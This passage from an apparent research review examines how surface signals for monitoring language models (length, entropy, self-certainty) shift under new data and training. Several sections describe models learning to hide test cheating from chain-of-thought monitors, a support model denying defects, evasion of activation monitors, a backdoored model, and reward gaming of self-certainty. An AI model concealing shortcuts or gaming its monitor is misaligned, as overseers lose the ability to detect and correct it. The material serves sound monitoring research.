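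Distribution shift can change how well a feature ranks outputs, where the threshold should be, or which end of the scale is risky. The ten invented tax answers, four of them wrong, show why these are separate problems. The firm's monitor flags any answer longer than 1,000 tokens. Its performance before and after three possible changes would be:

| Situation | AUROC | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
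|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.83 | 75% | 17% |
| A new model makes the same mistakes but writes three times as much | 0.83 | 100% | 83% |
| Wrong answers are no longer longer than right ones | 0.50 | 50% | 33% |
| Wrong answers are now mostly the short ones | 0.17 | 25% | 50% |

With the wordier model, length ranks the answers as well as before, but the old threshold flags nearly all of them. If the error rate hasn't changed, the firm can fix this without labelled answers by raising the threshold until the monitor again flags 40% of outputs. When length no longer ranks the answers, no threshold will help. When the ranking reverses, the firm could reverse the score, but it needs labelled answers to discover the problem. The last two rows can have the same ten lengths as the first, so a chart of output lengths would show no change.

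Real changes in length are often this large. Althoubi's two Qwen3 models wrote 4.5 times as many tokens with reasoning switched on as with it off, on the same problems. Length also differs greatly between reasoning models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), Zhai and colleagues split traces into steps and found that right answers to school mathematics problems took QwQ-32B an average of 23 steps, compared with 5.5 for a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

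Much of a reasoning trace's length is not needed to reach the answer. In more than half of QwQ's correct traces, the model still gave the right answer when researchers made it stop reasoning after the first step. A length threshold therefore depends partly on how much a model writes after it could already answer, so an operator who runs several models needs a threshold for each. When Braun and colleagues pooled three models' outputs on TriviaQA, the distribution of lengths had a second peak because the models' usual trace lengths differed.

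### From one benchmark to four others

Althoubi treated MATH-500 as the home benchmark, then measured the same signals on AIME, AMC, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The changes in AUROC were:

| Model | Length | Agreement between samples | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | −0.129 | −0.122 | +0.141 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | −0.111 | −0.113 | +0.146 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | −0.161 | −0.100 | 0.000 |
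| Olmo-3-Think-32B | −0.079 | +0.007 | +0.027 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | −0.111 | −0.114 | −0.013 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | −0.127 | −0.094 | +0.010 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.180 | −0.132 | +0.076 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.220 | −0.167 | +0.101 |

Length's score fell in every model. The loss was the largest of any signal in six models and within 0.003 of the largest in the other two. But length's MATH-500 scores were high enough that subtracting these losses still leaves about 0.71 to 0.78. The true loss is probably larger for the Gemma models, because responses that named no option raised those models' length scores on multiple choice.

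Much of the loss probably comes from the change in question type, since two of the four new benchmarks are multiple choice. On AMC, which consists of math problems like MATH-500, length scored 0.965, its highest in the study. A new set of similar problems is therefore a much easier test than a new type of question.

Log-probability improved in six of the eight models. It therefore transferred better than length in this test, but it is not necessarily a better signal, because a signal that does badly on the original benchmark has more room to improve.

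### Moving a learned score between model families

Althoubi also tested whether his linear model of six signals works on other model families. He fitted this selector on MATH-500, separately for each family, and applied it to all three families on the four new benchmarks. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the expected calibration error in brackets:

| Fitted on | Tested on Gemma-3 | Tested on Olmo-3 | Tested on Qwen3 |
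|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.819 (0.148) | 0.837 (0.343) | 0.728 (0.142) |
| Olmo-3 | 0.813 (0.264) | 0.870 (0.097) | 0.843 (0.152) |
| Qwen3 | 0.806 (0.189) | 0.864 (0.097) | 0.843 (0.099) |

Ranking mostly survived transfer between model families, with an AUROC of at least 0.806 in five of six cases. Calibration was less reliable. When the selector fitted on Gemma-3 scored Olmo-3's answers, its predicted probability that an answer was right was off by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points for Olmo-3's own selector. With errors that large, a rule such as "accept answers that are at least 90% likely to be right" would behave very differently from what the operator intended.

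Gemma-3's selector ranked Olmo-3's answers well but gave badly wrong probabilities. On Qwen3, its probabilities were about as accurate as on Gemma-3 itself, but its ranking was the worst in the table. Checking only the ranking or only the probabilities would have missed one of these problems.

These results also give only limited support to monitors that use little compute. Agreement between eight samples had the largest weight in every model's selector, so much of what transferred was a signal that requires repeated generation. The other five signals added little. Over all five benchmarks, the selector beat agreement alone by an average of 0.0118 AUROC, but that includes the benchmark used to fit it. On the four new benchmarks, the average difference was −0.0003. The selector did worse than agreement alone in five of the eight models, by as much as 0.039.

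### Does the task or the model matter more?

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks. The models had to stay faithful to a supplied text, answer short factual questions, write long factual answers, or decline questions about things that don't exist. The AUROCs, averaged over two Llama-2 models and one Mistral model, were:

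| Score | Supplied text | Short facts | Long answers | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Self-certainty | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

No score in the table works well on every task. Length is among the best on two tasks but useless on long answers. Mean token entropy is a moderate signal on short facts but falls below chance (0.5) on invented things. That last result also depends on the model. Entropy scored 0.56 for Mistral, so the Llama models pulled the average down.

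Agnimo and colleagues measured the stability of the methods' ranking with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When the task changed and the model stayed the same, the average $\tau$ was only 0.09 to 0.13, which means that any two methods kept their order about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. When the model changed and the task stayed the same, $\tau$ was 0.30 to 0.71, so about 65% to 86% of pairs kept their order. An operator who finds the best method for short questions therefore learns little about which will be best for summaries.

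On supplied text, sequence probability has an AUROC of 0.64, but dividing by length, as perplexity does, lowers it to 0.44, so much of sequence probability's success there seems to come from length. Among responses of similar length, sequence probability still scored 0.64 to 0.75 for Mistral, but it was near or below chance for both Llama models.

All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may be more consistent. Mason and Anand take the correlation between their four models' entropies as evidence that the signal generalises across architectures, but the correlation doesn't show that one entropy threshold would work for all four models.

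### Other languages

Token probabilities depend on the language as well as on the model's knowledge. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports low first-token entropy in languages with plenty of training data and much higher entropy in languages with little. An entropy threshold set in English would raise more alarms in languages with little training data. Some of the extra alarms may be correct, since models often make more mistakes in these languages. The operator therefore has to measure the false positive rate in each language.

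Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, found a similar difference between English and Arabic. Arabic token probabilities were lower and more spread out, which the researchers attribute to the language's complex word forms. Rescaling Arabic scores with the English mean and standard deviation distorted them, so they ranked each feature's values within each language and converted the ranks to a common distribution. This needs a batch of outputs in the new language but no labels. It can correct the scale, but not a feature that no longer ranks answers well. Probability features were less consistent than the other two groups tested, which were based on the models' hidden states and attention.

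Recalibrating on one dataset can make calibration worse on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested two versions of a calibration method. The version based on token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data, but when moved from one mathematics dataset to another, it did worse than the raw token probabilities it was meant to improve, probably because the relationship between token probability and agreement differed between the datasets.

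### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

*Conformal risk control* uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps an error rate below a chosen limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that check an output as the model writes it. At each step $t$ the monitor computes a safety score $s_t$, and it raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ produces more alarms, both true and false.

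To limit the false positive rate to $\epsilon$, the operator collects $n$ good outputs and calculates the share $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ that each possible threshold would flag. The method picks the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

If the threshold flags $k$ of the $n$ good outputs, the left side is $(k+1)/(n+1)$. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next output, which the operator hasn't seen yet, as a false alarm. With 99 good outputs and a limit of 5%, $k$ can be at most 4. With fewer than 19 good outputs, even a threshold that flags none of them fails the test at this limit.

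This guarantee is an average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, and an unlucky sample can produce a threshold with too many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues also use a stricter version, in which the limit holds with a chosen probability such as 95%, but this requires more data. Even the most cautious threshold, which flags none of the $n$ good outputs, can exceed the limit if the sample happens to contain no risky-looking ones. The chance of this is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, and keeping it below 5% takes 59 good outputs for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) traces such minimum sample sizes to statistical work that predates language-model monitoring.

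The guarantee only limits false alarms, so even a useless signal can satisfy it. Schirmer and colleagues compared two signals on mathematics problems answered by Mistral-7B. One was a separate model's score for each step, and the other was the lowest token log-probability in the step, which requires no extra model. With a false-alarm limit near 30%, the separate model's scores caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while log-probability caught about 50%. Flagging solutions at random would have caught about 30%.

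An operator can instead limit the share of bad outputs that the monitor misses by calibrating on bad outputs and choosing the lowest threshold that meets the limit. This causes more false alarms, and in these tests the increase was larger for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for Mistral, which solved 26%.

### What is left of the guarantee after a shift

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration outputs and the live ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. In practice, both have to come from the same mix of users, questions, prompts and model settings. A change of language or task breaks this assumption, so its guarantee no longer applies.

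A weaker limit remains if the operator knows how much of the traffic has changed. Suppose a share $m$ of good outputs is of a new kind and the rest still resembles the calibration data. In the worst case the monitor flags every new output, so

$$\text{false positive rate} \le (1-m)\,\epsilon + m$$

With a 5% limit, the rate could reach 14.5% if 10% of the traffic is new, and 100% if all of it is.

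The false positive rate can also rise when a familiar kind of traffic becomes more common, because an average of 5% may combine very different rates. Longer responses give a monitor that checks every token more chances to raise an alarm, and *TRACE* (2026) warns that the overall rate can hide a concentration of false alarms on long responses. If each token of a good response had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering the alarm, the monitor would flag 5% of 500-token responses but 39% of 5,000-token ones. The false positive rate would then rise if users started asking for longer reports, even if the model hadn't changed.

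*Conformal decision theory* avoids the exchangeability assumption by adjusting the threshold during use. It controls the long-run error rate without assumptions about the data's distribution, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). In a simple version with a 5% limit, each false alarm makes the monitor 19 units less sensitive, and each good output it passes makes it one unit more sensitive. These adjustments balance when the monitor flags one good output in 20. However, the operator has to keep finding out which outputs were good, and the error rate can be far above the limit for a while after a sudden change.

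### What to measure again

Althoubi and Agnimo and colleagues compared different models, not successive versions of the same one, so the evidence on routine updates is indirect. Their results still suggest which checks an operator should repeat:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New subject or question format | Ranking first, since length and entropy can lose their signal; then the threshold |
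| Reasoning switched on or off, or a new effort setting | The length threshold, and the direction of answer log-probability |
| New model or model version | Ranking, direction, threshold and any predicted probabilities |
| New language | The false positive rate in that language, and ranking |
| New prompt that asks for shorter or longer answers | The length threshold, and whether length still ranks answers |

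After every update, a firm can rerun a fixed set of old questions and compare the distributions of output length and entropy. This requires no labels and will reveal most changes of scale. The firm can then reset the threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of outputs as before.

Checking the monitor's ranking and direction requires labelled answers, and wrong answers are the hardest to collect. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, finding 50 wrong answers means checking about 1,000. The firm needs to check some unflagged answers at random as well as flagged ones, because a monitor whose direction has reversed would leave most of the wrong answers unflagged.

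## Does training pressure destroy the signals?

When developers train a model to get more answers right, the monitor's threshold usually fails before its ranking does. The damage is much worse when they reward the model for a good monitor score, because the score can then improve while the behaviour stays the same or gets worse.

### Two ways for a score to fall

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a coding model sometimes takes a shortcut, such as writing a program that only returns the answers to the tests it has seen. A monitor searches the reasoning trace for signs of this. Ignoring false alarms, the share of outputs it flags is

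$$\text{flagged share} = b \times v$$

where $b$ is the share of outputs that take the shortcut and $v$ is the share of those in which the trace shows it. If $b$ is 40% and $v$ is 90%, the monitor flags 36% of outputs. If that figure later drops to 9%, the model may have cut its shortcuts to 10% of outputs. It may also be taking as many as before and showing only 22.5% of them.

Training favours whichever change pays better and is easier to reach. Say that passing the tests earns 1 point, an alarm costs 0.5, and an honest attempt passes 30% of the time:

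| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it in the trace | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

Raising the penalty for an alarm to 0.9 makes honest work more rewarding than an open shortcut, which now earns 0.1. The silent shortcut still earns the most. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already produces, so a model that almost never takes silent shortcuts may settle on honest work.

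None of this happens if the operator uses the monitor only as a filter. If a firm holds back the riskiest 10% of its model's answers, the model doesn't change, and next month's mistakes will look like today's. Using the monitor's score as a reward changes the model's weights, so the outputs drift towards whatever scores well.

Researchers used self-certainty to pick the best of several answers before Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) made it a training reward in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* that using it as a reward assumes the statistic will stay useful as the model changes.

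A filter used for monitoring can also act as a weak reward if a developer trains a model on the outputs that passed it or releases whichever version sets off the fewest alarms.

### Ordinary training raises confidence in wrong answers too

GRPO is a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on whether its answers pass an automatic check. The check doesn't measure the model's confidence, but training raises it anyway. Each update moves probability towards tokens from successful answers, and over many updates the alternatives become less likely. Researchers call a steep fall to very low entropy *entropy collapse*.

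Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Before training, right answers generally had a higher average log-probability per token than wrong answers. Training raised this average in both groups and narrowed the gap.

To see whether entropy was involved, they added a term to the training objective:

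$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \alpha H$$

Here $H$ is the model's average token entropy. A positive $\alpha$ rewards spread-out probabilities, and a negative $\alpha$ rewards concentrated ones. Overconfidence was worst at $\alpha = -0.001$, milder with no entropy term, and milder still at 0.001 and 0.002. Entropy collapse followed a similar order. Since only $\alpha$ differed between these runs, the link between collapse and miscalibration is unlikely to be a coincidence.

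Training can narrow the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers without making a monitor worse at ranking them. Suppose confidence averages 0.90 for right answers and 0.80 for wrong ones, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. If training moves the averages to 0.99 and 0.98 and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.005, the groups are still two standard deviations apart, and the AUROC stays at 0.92. But an alarm that goes off below 0.85 would catch none of the wrong answers, down from 84% before.

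Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found something close to this pattern. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, for about 120 steps of GRPO. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Averages over five mathematics tests changed as follows:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
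|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC of token-probability confidence | 0.776 | 0.749 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Overconfidence here is calibration error counted only in the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It grew even though the model got better at mathematics. Token probabilities ranked answers almost as well as before, but stated confidence, which was already weak at this, fell almost to chance level. On three programming tests, the average AUROC of the model's confidence rose from 0.698 to 0.767.

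The calibration figures aren't fully consistent. If confidence on AIME 2024 averaged 0.98 and accuracy was 42.5%, the calibration error must be at least 0.55, but Ma and colleagues report 0.370. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size.

### Does higher accuracy require lower entropy?

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence is built into RLVR. The average reward equals the total probability that the model gives to right answers. They conclude that any model maximising this reward must put all its probability on a single right answer.

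Maximizing the reward doesn't require entropy to collapse, because the reward is the same however the model spreads its probability among right answers. For example, a model that divides its probability evenly between two right solutions earns the full reward, and its entropy over the two is 0.69 nats. Collapse is still one possible result of training.

Jin and colleagues' experiments support this. In one run, they applied the entropy term only when entropy fell below its level before training, and kept strengthening it while entropy stayed below that level. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and hovered around its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the term.

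Other training settings also changed entropy. In GRPO, pushing a token's probability up or down past a set limit brings no further gain in the training objective. Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 was enough to prevent entropy collapse, because unlikely tokens in good answers could then gain more probability. Training on fewer problems generally lowered entropy further, although a model trained on about 600 problems did about as well as one trained on 17,000.

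Two versions of a model can therefore have similar accuracy but need very different entropy thresholds. The shift may also differ between subjects. Jin and colleagues measured entropy on the prompts themselves and found that it fell more for prompts like those used in training.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence more accurately. The obvious method is to add a calibration term to the reward, but this can make the model's answers less accurate. Ma and colleagues compared one such method, RLCR, with plain GRPO on AIME 2024. RLCR cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.515 to 0.224, but accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%.

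Ma and colleagues trace the conflict between improving accuracy and reducing overconfidence to the direction of the updates. When confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, an update that raises accuracy also tends to raise confidence, but an overconfident model needs lower confidence.

Their own method, DCPO, separates the two. The model writes its answer and then a confidence number $c$. The tokens of the answer earn a reward for being right, and the tokens of the number earn

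$$R_c = -\left|\,c - \left(\lambda \bar{R} + (1-\lambda)R\right)\right|$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{R}$ is the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If the model solves a question in six of eight attempts, a reward based only on $R$ would be highest on average for $c = 1$. A reward based only on $\bar{R}$ is highest at 0.75, which is the model's real success rate.

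DCPO roughly matched GRPO's accuracy. On AIME 2024, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.914 after DCPO and 0.556 after GRPO, although the test has only 30 problems. DCPO's reward is harder to game than most because it compares the model's stated confidence with actual results, so it doesn't reward the model just for sounding sure. However, it requires training questions with known answers.

### Rewards for brevity

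Long reasoning traces are expensive, so some developers reward short ones. This puts direct pressure on length as a signal. In the method that Yi and colleagues used to shorten answers, an answer of $\ell$ tokens earns

$$r = \alpha R - \beta\,|\ell - \ell^*|$$

where $\ell^*$ is the length of the shortest right answer in the group. In one version, $\alpha$ was 1 and $\beta$ was 0.001. A right answer that ran 2,000 tokens over $\ell^*$ then earned −1, while a wrong answer of exactly $\ell^*$ tokens earned 0. Training therefore pulls right and wrong attempts at the same question towards the same length. If it fully succeeded, length could no longer tell them apart.

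Differences in length between questions should survive training better, because $\ell^*$ is usually larger for harder problems. After training, Yi and colleagues' 7B model averaged 5,288 tokens on AIME, with 53.3% of answers correct, and 2,580 on the easier AMC, with 75.9% correct. AIME answers were about 1.5 times as long as AMC answers before training and about twice as long afterwards. But on Minerva, another mathematics test, the trained model averaged only 1,341 tokens and got 44.1% right, so shorter answers did not always go with higher accuracy across tests.

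We don't know how well length predicts errors after training that targets length. Yi and colleagues found that wrong attempts run longer than right ones, but they measured this in the original models. In Devic and colleagues' GRPO experiment, reasoning training slightly strengthened the signal, but it had no length penalty, so the result is weak evidence about training that does target length. An operator would need to set a new threshold and measure AUROC again, preferably by comparing attempts at the same question.

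Brevity training also changes the words that hedging monitors count. Yi and colleagues had a Gemini model classify the sentences in the 7B model's traces on MATH problems. After training, the share of text devoted to checking and self-correction was 14.1 percentage points lower, and the share devoted to exploring alternatives was 3.9 points lower. SelfDoubt's hedge-to-verify ratio has checking words in its denominator, so it could rise simply because the model had learned to check less.

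### Rewards for style

Many developers also train models on the scores of a *reward model*, which is itself trained on examples of preferred and rejected answers. If the reward model gives higher scores to long or confident answers, training will make answers longer and remove hedges, whether or not accuracy changes. Length and hedging would then partly reflect what the reward model scores highly.

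The evidence is thin. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) studied reward models that had learned to prefer harmful advice. They matched the harmful and sound answers for length and hedging, and generated them separately to keep out stylistic cues that a reward model could learn instead of the content. This precaution suggests that researchers take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how much length or hedging affects a typical reward model's scores.

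### What happens when confidence is the reward?

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, is a direct test of Goodhart's law on a surface feature. It runs GRPO without an answer key. The model writes several answers to each problem, seven in the main experiments, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{u_i - \text{mean}(u)}{\text{standard deviation}(u)}$$

where $u_i$ is the answer's self-certainty. Training then makes the most self-certain answers more likely.

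This worked surprisingly well at first. Training on MATH problems raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO with the correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, but fell to 8.5% with GRPO. Confident answers were evidently correct often enough for confidence to replace the correct answers as a training signal.

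Zhao and colleagues then used a frozen copy of the original model to calculate self-certainty while they continued training the other copy. Around step 100, the trained model began adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so predictable extra text raises it. If a 200-token answer averages 10 and the model adds 300 tokens that average 20, the new average is 16, although the original answer is no better.

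In the standard version of Intuitor, the model being trained also calculates the score, so the scorer changes during training. Zhao and colleagues saw no such exploitation of the score in those runs. After Intuitor training, self-certainty separated right from wrong answers on MATH-500 better than it did after GRPO training.

Using self-certainty directly as the loss function raised accuracy briefly, but then the model collapsed. Intuitor instead uses the score only to decide which sampled answers to reinforce, which makes it harder for the model to raise its certainty without writing different answers.

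Rewards based on other token statistics failed in ways that their formulas would predict:

| Reward | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low token entropy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | The model produced the same character for every prompt |
| Low token entropy | Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy peaked, then declined steadily |
| Total log-probability | Qwen2.5-3B | Answers shrank rapidly and accuracy dropped |
| Mean log-probability | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Answers grew too long and performance fell |

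A model can raise its total log-probability by writing less, and its mean by adding predictable tokens.

### Longer training

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that rewarding self-certainty fails if it goes on long enough. In *No Free Lunch*, they rewarded self-certainty, low token entropy or high mean log-probability. With the general-purpose base models they tested, accuracy usually rose for about 20 steps and then fell, eventually below its starting level. But Qwen2.5-Math, which had already been trained extensively on mathematics, kept improving.

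Much of the early gain came from better formatting. On MATH-500, the number of correct answers Qwen2.5-3B gave in the required format rose from 260 to 288 after 20 training steps. The number correct in any format went from 291 to 289 over the same period, then fell to 261 by step 40.

Words such as "wait", "but" and "because" also became rarer in Qwen3-1.7B's answers, with their frequency falling from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps of self-certainty training. A monitor that counts such words would report less doubt while the model's reasoning was getting worse. Nyandwi and colleagues found far more expressed doubt in reasoning models than in ordinary ones, so different kinds of training can push the same feature in opposite directions.

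Lu and colleagues report the clearest failure. When they continued Intuitor training on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty rose while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell to zero. A monitor that used self-certainty with a fixed threshold would have rated the broken models as safer than the originals.

These results conflict with the stable runs that Zhao and colleagues describe. In their comparison with entropy, Qwen2.5-3B stayed near its peak accuracy through two passes over the data, but Zhang and colleagues saw the same base model decline. Training settings probably explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues' original recipe made a 7B model collapse at the start of training, and they needed a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more samples per problem to prevent it. A scorer that changes with the model therefore removes one way to exploit the reward,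 but doesn't give lasting protection.

Part of the weakness comes from averaging. Lu and colleagues sorted each answer's tokens by certainty and rewarded only one band at a time. Rewarding the most certain tenth produced quick gains and then a steep decline, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain, with accuracy ending at about 60%.

Their method compares answers at several points in this ranking. An answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other eligible answers to the same problem. Across 12 benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 24.0% before training, 34.5% at Intuitor's best checkpoint, and 39.2% at the end of training with the new method. A score based on the full range of certainty in an answer seems harder to inflate than a simple average.

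### Can training change entropy without changing correctness?

Standard training can tune entropy separately from correctness, which contradicts a literal reading of one of Mason and Anand's arguments for preferring entropy to text features. Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level by adding one term to the objective, and accuracy still rose. Reinforcement learning has long used such entropy terms, so this counts as standard training. In Lu and colleagues' runs, confidence rose as accuracy fell to zero.

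Entropy can even change while the text stays the same. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If training multiplies their raw scores by five, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.36 nats. The first token is still more likely. If the same thing happened at every step, an operator who always picks the most likely token would get the same text with much lower entropy.

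When training sharpens all the probabilities in a similar way, wrong answers can still have higher entropy than right ones, so the operator mainly needs a new threshold. Entropy becomes useless only if training makes the model as certain of its wrong answers as of its right ones. GRPO had little of this effect in Ma and colleagues' mathematics tests, lowering the AUROC of token probabilities by only 0.027.

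More targeted training can destroy the signals, though. Asad and colleagues tested a backdoored Qwen2.5-72B and found that token probabilities were no better than chance at revealing its false answers. Entropy is probably harder to fake than a hedging word, which a model can leave out. But a developer can't assume that entropy will stay informative after training, especially when confidence is part of the reward.

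### Penalties on written reasoning

Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning may change the writing without changing the model's behaviour. In the simple formula, $v$ then falls while $b$ stays high, so a monitor that searches the traces for admissions raises fewer alarms even though the model takes as many shortcuts as before.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of concealment in an experiment reported in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They trained a 7B Qwen model on hard mathematics problems, using a faulty check that accepted any negative number as correct. Part of the reward came from a second model that judged the reasoning. The trained model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the faulty check.

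Keeping the monitor out of the reward removes this incentive, but it isn't a complete defence. Anwar and colleagues also found that reasoning can become misleading without any training pressure on it. Models can also learn to evade monitors that read their internal activations, while behaving as before, according to research reviewed in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026).

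### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Training can also repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues rewarded reasoning that carries information about the answer that follows. For each question $x$, the model writes $n$ reasoning traces $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each followed by an answer. The reward for trace $i$, whose answer $o_i$ has $|o_i|$ tokens, is

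$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

The first term measures how likely the answer is after its own trace, and the second measures how likely it is on average across all the traces. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average of all four is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the probability is 0.8 after all four traces, the reasoning makes no difference to the answer, and the reward is zero.

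A model could earn this reward by learning a private code in which harmless phrases stand for particular answers. The method discourages this by penalising changes in how likely each answer is after a given trace. It uses no labelled examples of misbehaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative. One was GPT-OSS-120B after training to shorten its reasoning. A judge model rated how complete and readable its GPQA-Diamond traces were on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average had fallen from 3.794 to 3.480. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the token savings.

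The other two models had learned to hide misconduct. One was a coding model that cheated on tests, and the other a customer-support model that denied product defects:

| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model: share of answers that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding model: share of cheating the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Support model: share of replies that deny a known defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
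| Support model: share of denials the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The repair made misconduct rarer and easier to detect, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the coding model's remaining cheating. Researchers had created all three problems deliberately, so the method might work less well on a model that became hard to monitor for other reasons.

The monitors in these tests were language models that read the reasoning for meaning, so the results don't show that surface features also recover. On a set of ethical questions, the repair training lengthened GPT-OSS-20B's average trace from 32.7 to 61.4 sentences, so a length monitor would need a new threshold afterwards.

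## How do surface features compare with monitors that read the model's activations?

Activation probes usually detect false statements better than token entropy or perplexity, by a wide margin in long answers and a narrower one on short questions. It is much less clear how probes compare with answer length as a predictor, because the main studies of probes don't test it. For unsafe behaviour, researchers mostly compare probes with a second language model that reads the text, with mixed results.

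### How a linear probe works

When a model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models probed in *Telling FIBS*, the list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

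Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. If a hidden state had only three numbers, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −1, the sum would be 0.5 and the probability 0.62.

To train the probe, the developer needs text in which each token or each whole output is labeled 1 (bad) or 0 (good). The loss for an example is $-\ln p$ if the label is 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is 0. A probability of 0.62 gives a loss of 0.47 if the label is 1 and 0.97 if it is 0. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to lower the average loss and leaves the language model unchanged.

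The probe needs only 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly nine billion for a model with nine billion parameters. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* uses 0.1% of the model's compute as an illustrative figure, because the true figure depends on confidential details of Anthropic's models. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25%.

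The larger expense of a probe is the labels it needs for training, which entropy and length don't need to produce a score. A probe also needs the model's hidden states, so only someone who runs the model can use it directly.

### Invented facts in long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that mark invented names, dates and citations as the model writes. They prompted models for long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity. An entity counted as fabricated if the search didn't support it or found too little information.

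These labels are noisy. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

A label covers a whole entity, although the error may sit in one token. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture of two losses:

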